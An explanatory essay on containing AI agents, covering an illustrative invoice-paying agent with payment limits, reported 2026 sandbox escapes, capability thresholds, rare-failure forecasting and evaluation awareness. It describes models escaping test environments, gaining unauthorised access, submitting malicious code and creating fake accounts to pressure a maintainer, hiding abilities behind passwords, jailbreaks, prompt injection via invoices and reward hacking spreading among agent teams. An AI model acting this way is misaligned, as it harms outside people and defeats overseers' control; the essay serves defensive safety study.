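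### Limiting what an agent can do

An engineer who can't describe the inputs an agent will receive can still limit what the agent may do. Reactor designers do this when they assume that an AI will send the worst command its connections allow.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do (the "blast radius"). Better training has reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Anthropic would have refused to grant that access a year earlier.

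Anthropic first tried to control its programming agent by asking users to approve each action. Users approved about 93% of the requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, since many requests were no doubt reasonable, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. It therefore recommends using the agent's environment to limit the damage the agent can do.

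A developer can also restrict what users receive without restricting what they send. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that a malicious user with direct access to a model can steer it towards harm, but that the risk is much lower if users can receive only a particular product, such as a security alert or a patch for a software flaw.

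### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its suppliers' invoices. (All figures are illustrative.) The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and asks a payment program to pay it. The payment program contains no AI and enforces these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Payees | 400 approved suppliers, whose bank details the agent can't change |
| Paperwork | An order and a delivery record, both created by other staff |
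| Single payment | Up to $5,000, unless a person approves it |
| Daily total | $80,000, including payments that a person approved |
| Delay | Each payment waits 24 hours, and staff can cancel it in that time |
| Tools | Access to invoices and orders, but not to email or the web |

The agent's inputs are open-ended, but the payment program checks the payee, the amount and the paperwork. People can describe those conditions and software can detect them, so the envelope can be written without describing every invoice the agent might read.

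To find the worst plausible failure, the engineers assume that the agent does the most harm its permissions allow. The cause could be a malfunction or prompt injection, in which a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice, but the calculation is the same. In the worst case, the agent spends the full $80,000 every day on payments the company doesn't owe, to an approved supplier whose account a criminal controls. The engineers don't count on the paperwork check or the person who approves large payments to prevent this.

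If staff check the payments every four days, the agent could request $320,000 before anyone notices. Staff could still cancel the last day's payments, so the company could lose $240,000. Checking every day, before the 24-hour delay runs out, would let them cancel nearly everything, and wouldn't require the company to understand the AI any better.

In its safe state, the payment program stops accepting requests, keeps the queue and alerts the accounts staff. Most suppliers allow 30 days for payment, so a halt of a few days does little harm. But the company's insurance could lapse if a premium is due during the halt, so staff need a list of urgent bills and a way to pay them by hand. With those arrangements, the company could make an envelope-constrained claim in its safety case, because the system detects when it reaches its limits and stops.

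A helpful change can easily break the envelope. Suppose a manager gives the agent email access so it can follow up on missing delivery records. The agent could now send confidential prices to a competitor or persuade a colleague to create a false order, and the $80,000 limit covers neither. Capping consequences works well for money, which a program can count, but much less well for information or persuasion.

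### When agents cross the boundary

The calculation for the invoice agent also assumes that the agent can't cause the payment program to fail. In the summer of 2026, barriers around more capable agents failed. Companies usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks they can reach.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a review that followed found Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and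 security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both the company's operational security and the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident that month. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access so that it had the tools a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody came to harm.

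The single permission "internet access" allowed a very wide range of actions. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is the assumption behind the invoice agent's limits.

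*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) points out that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox and can also do more once outside. A higher river, by contrast, pushes harder on a flood wall but doesn't get better at finding its weak points. Because greater capability makes an escape both more likely and more harmful, engineers can't estimate the likelihood and the harm separately and multiply them.

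Siren, a test O'Rahilly and Kaviani built at Anthropic, gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, enough to bring a rate of one in four down to one in a hundred.

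Newer models seem to respect such boundaries more. Pogorelec reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The scenarios are designed to elicit this behavior, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary work. But an agent that faced 100 such scenarios, with an independent 3.1% chance of crossing the boundary in each, would have about a 96% chance of crossing it at least once, so a company can't rely on the agent's own behavior as its main barrier.

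The improvement also means that testing at the boundary requires more scenarios. Testers would need seven scenarios for a 95% chance of catching Mythos 5 at least once, but 96 for the same chance with Mythos 5.2. If they ran only the original seven on Mythos 5.2, they would usually catch nothing.

### How developers choose severe scenarios

A company that sells access to a general-purpose model can't analyze every customer's worst plausible failure. Developers instead rely mainly on capability thresholds. For each threshold, they specify a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and commit to extra precautions once a model has it.

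Testers then try to draw out the most the model can do. They may switch off its refusals, give it better tools, allow it many attempts or train it further on the dangerous task. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the company's threshold for high capability in both fields.

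The retrained model serves as a bounding case. If the most dangerous version OpenAI could make stays below the threshold, versions made by less skilled attackers should too. The argument depends on OpenAI having tried as hard as any attacker will. Training methods improve, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Testers also have to worry that a model is hiding an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the full ability without the password. The method was less reliable without high-quality examples, which testers may usually lack once models surpass them.

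Some developers leave a margin as well. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic aimed to set its warning level so that a model there would need about six times as much effective computing to become dangerous. (Effective computing counts better training methods as well as more computing.) It planned to test again after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Airliner wings have the same safety factor, but a record of safe flights supports it, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. A new tool or a better prompt can also make a model more dangerous without further training.

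The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't set a size for the margin. Setting one would be hard because nobody knows how far a given test score is from a disaster.

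### Thresholds without accidents

Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for measuring what a model can do instead of the risk it poses. Aviation regulators require that failures preventing continued safe flight happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold, by contrast, mostly shows that harm is possible, and often leaves out how many people would attempt it, what else they would need and how well their targets could defend themselves. Developers also find it harder to justify a particular precaution, or decide how strong it should be, when a threshold is not tied to an accident.

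Engineers who designed a flood wall this way would measure how much water the clouds could hold without modeling the river. That would give them some reason to build a wall, but they could not work out how high it should be.

Ziosi and colleagues also warn about "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. Developers choose different baselines, including their competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without any single increase looking alarming.

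*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to restore the link to accidents. A developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a tolerance, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then break the attack into steps and estimate how much a given model ability would help with each. They use these estimates to derive a pair of thresholds, which require safeguards of a certain strength once the model reaches a certain score on a test.

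Suppose the experts estimate that a model with no safeguards would create a 40% chance of such an attack in a year. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, that is an average of about 0.51 attacks a year, because 1 − e^(−0.51) is about 40%. To reduce the chance to 10%, or about 0.105 attacks a year, the safeguards must stop about 79% of attacks. If a better model raises the chance without safeguards to 80%, they must stop about 93.5%.

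The method shows how much stronger the safeguards must become, which a capability threshold alone can't do. But the whole result depends on the 40%, which is a judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest basing such figures on tests and structured surveys of experts. Reactor engineers had much the same difficulty in the 1950s when deciding which accidents were credible.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. METR's finding that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one relied on a programming task and information from Anthropic.

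### Failures too rare to see in testing

Even a well-chosen scenario may not reveal a behaviour that occurs very rarely. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million uses. The chance that it happens at least once in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

so testers will almost certainly miss it. If people then use the model 100 million times, they can expect to see it about 100 times. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would allow 30,000 failures in the same number of uses.

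In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed forecasting such behaviour by estimating, for each prompt, how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful output. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They can therefore measure a chance of one in a billion without running the model a billion times.

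They then look only at the prompts with the highest probabilities, in the way hydrologists study the largest floods. If *p* is a prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, they give it the score

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record events, suggests that for the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fit that line to the worst prompts in a small sample and extend it to the number of prompts the model will receive in use.

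For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^9 chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The tenfold increase in prompts cuts the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces the harmful output |
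|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

Someone who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that produces a dangerous result about once in every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing actions that gain power. The forecasts remained useful for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample contained. Their method improves on counting failures because it uses tests in which nothing went wrong.

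Like the hydrologists' curve, the line can mislead if the future differs from the sample. The method needs test prompts that resemble those people will actually send, and someone has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance. It also works better for accidental failures than for deliberate attacks. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues repeatedly sent slightly altered versions of forbidden requests to leading models. With 10,000 versions of each request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, so developers can also forecast how often repeated attempts will succeed, but only for methods of attack they already know.

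### Models that suspect a test

All this testing assumes that a model behaves in use as it does in a test. The same assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

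Language models can suspect that they are being tested without anyone programming them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Suppose testers run 1,000 such cases and see no bad behaviour. Only about 40 of them would show how the model acts when it doesn't raise the possibility. If suspicion changes its behaviour, the testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. With 1,000 clean tests, they could normally put that limit at 0.3%.

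That reading is pessimistic, because a model may consider the possibility and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses evidence from Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema rightly criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody knows which way to correct the test results.

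A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look too safe, or worse, which makes it look too dangerous. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation can also cause harm outside tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created AISI's July incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

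As with the diesel cars, the natural remedy is to watch the model in ordinary use. Developers commonly have a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This monitor is a guard, but a complex one, and it works only if the agent's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that after the summer's escapes, companies rushed to tighten containment while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. The invoice agent is easier to watch because its worst actions appear in a list of payments, which staff can check without reading its reasoning.

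### Agents that check each other's work

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, with some checking the work of others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

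In an illustrative example, one agent does a job and another checks it, and each cheats 2% of the time when it works alone. If they cheat independently, both cheat in 1 job in 2,500. If the checker's rate rises to 40% whenever the first agent cheats, both cheat in 1 job in 125, 20 times as often. A third agent that could see the other two might then add much less protection than we would expect from its own record.

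This would be an unusual common-cause failure. Dirty fuel stops all of a ship's engines at once, but the failure doesn't spread from one engine to another. Agents in a team can share a fault because they run on the same model, and they might also copy one from each other while they work. Testing each agent alone would miss any copying, so testers need to put a cheating agent into the team and see whether the cheating spreads.

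Operators can also change what the checker sees. The doctors who record their own reading before looking at the AI's keep some independence. Similarly, a checking agent could work from the original order and delivery record without seeing the first agent's reasoning or how other agents got their work accepted. For the invoices, the payment program is a better last check than another agent because it applies the same $80,000 limit whatever the agents have learned from each other.
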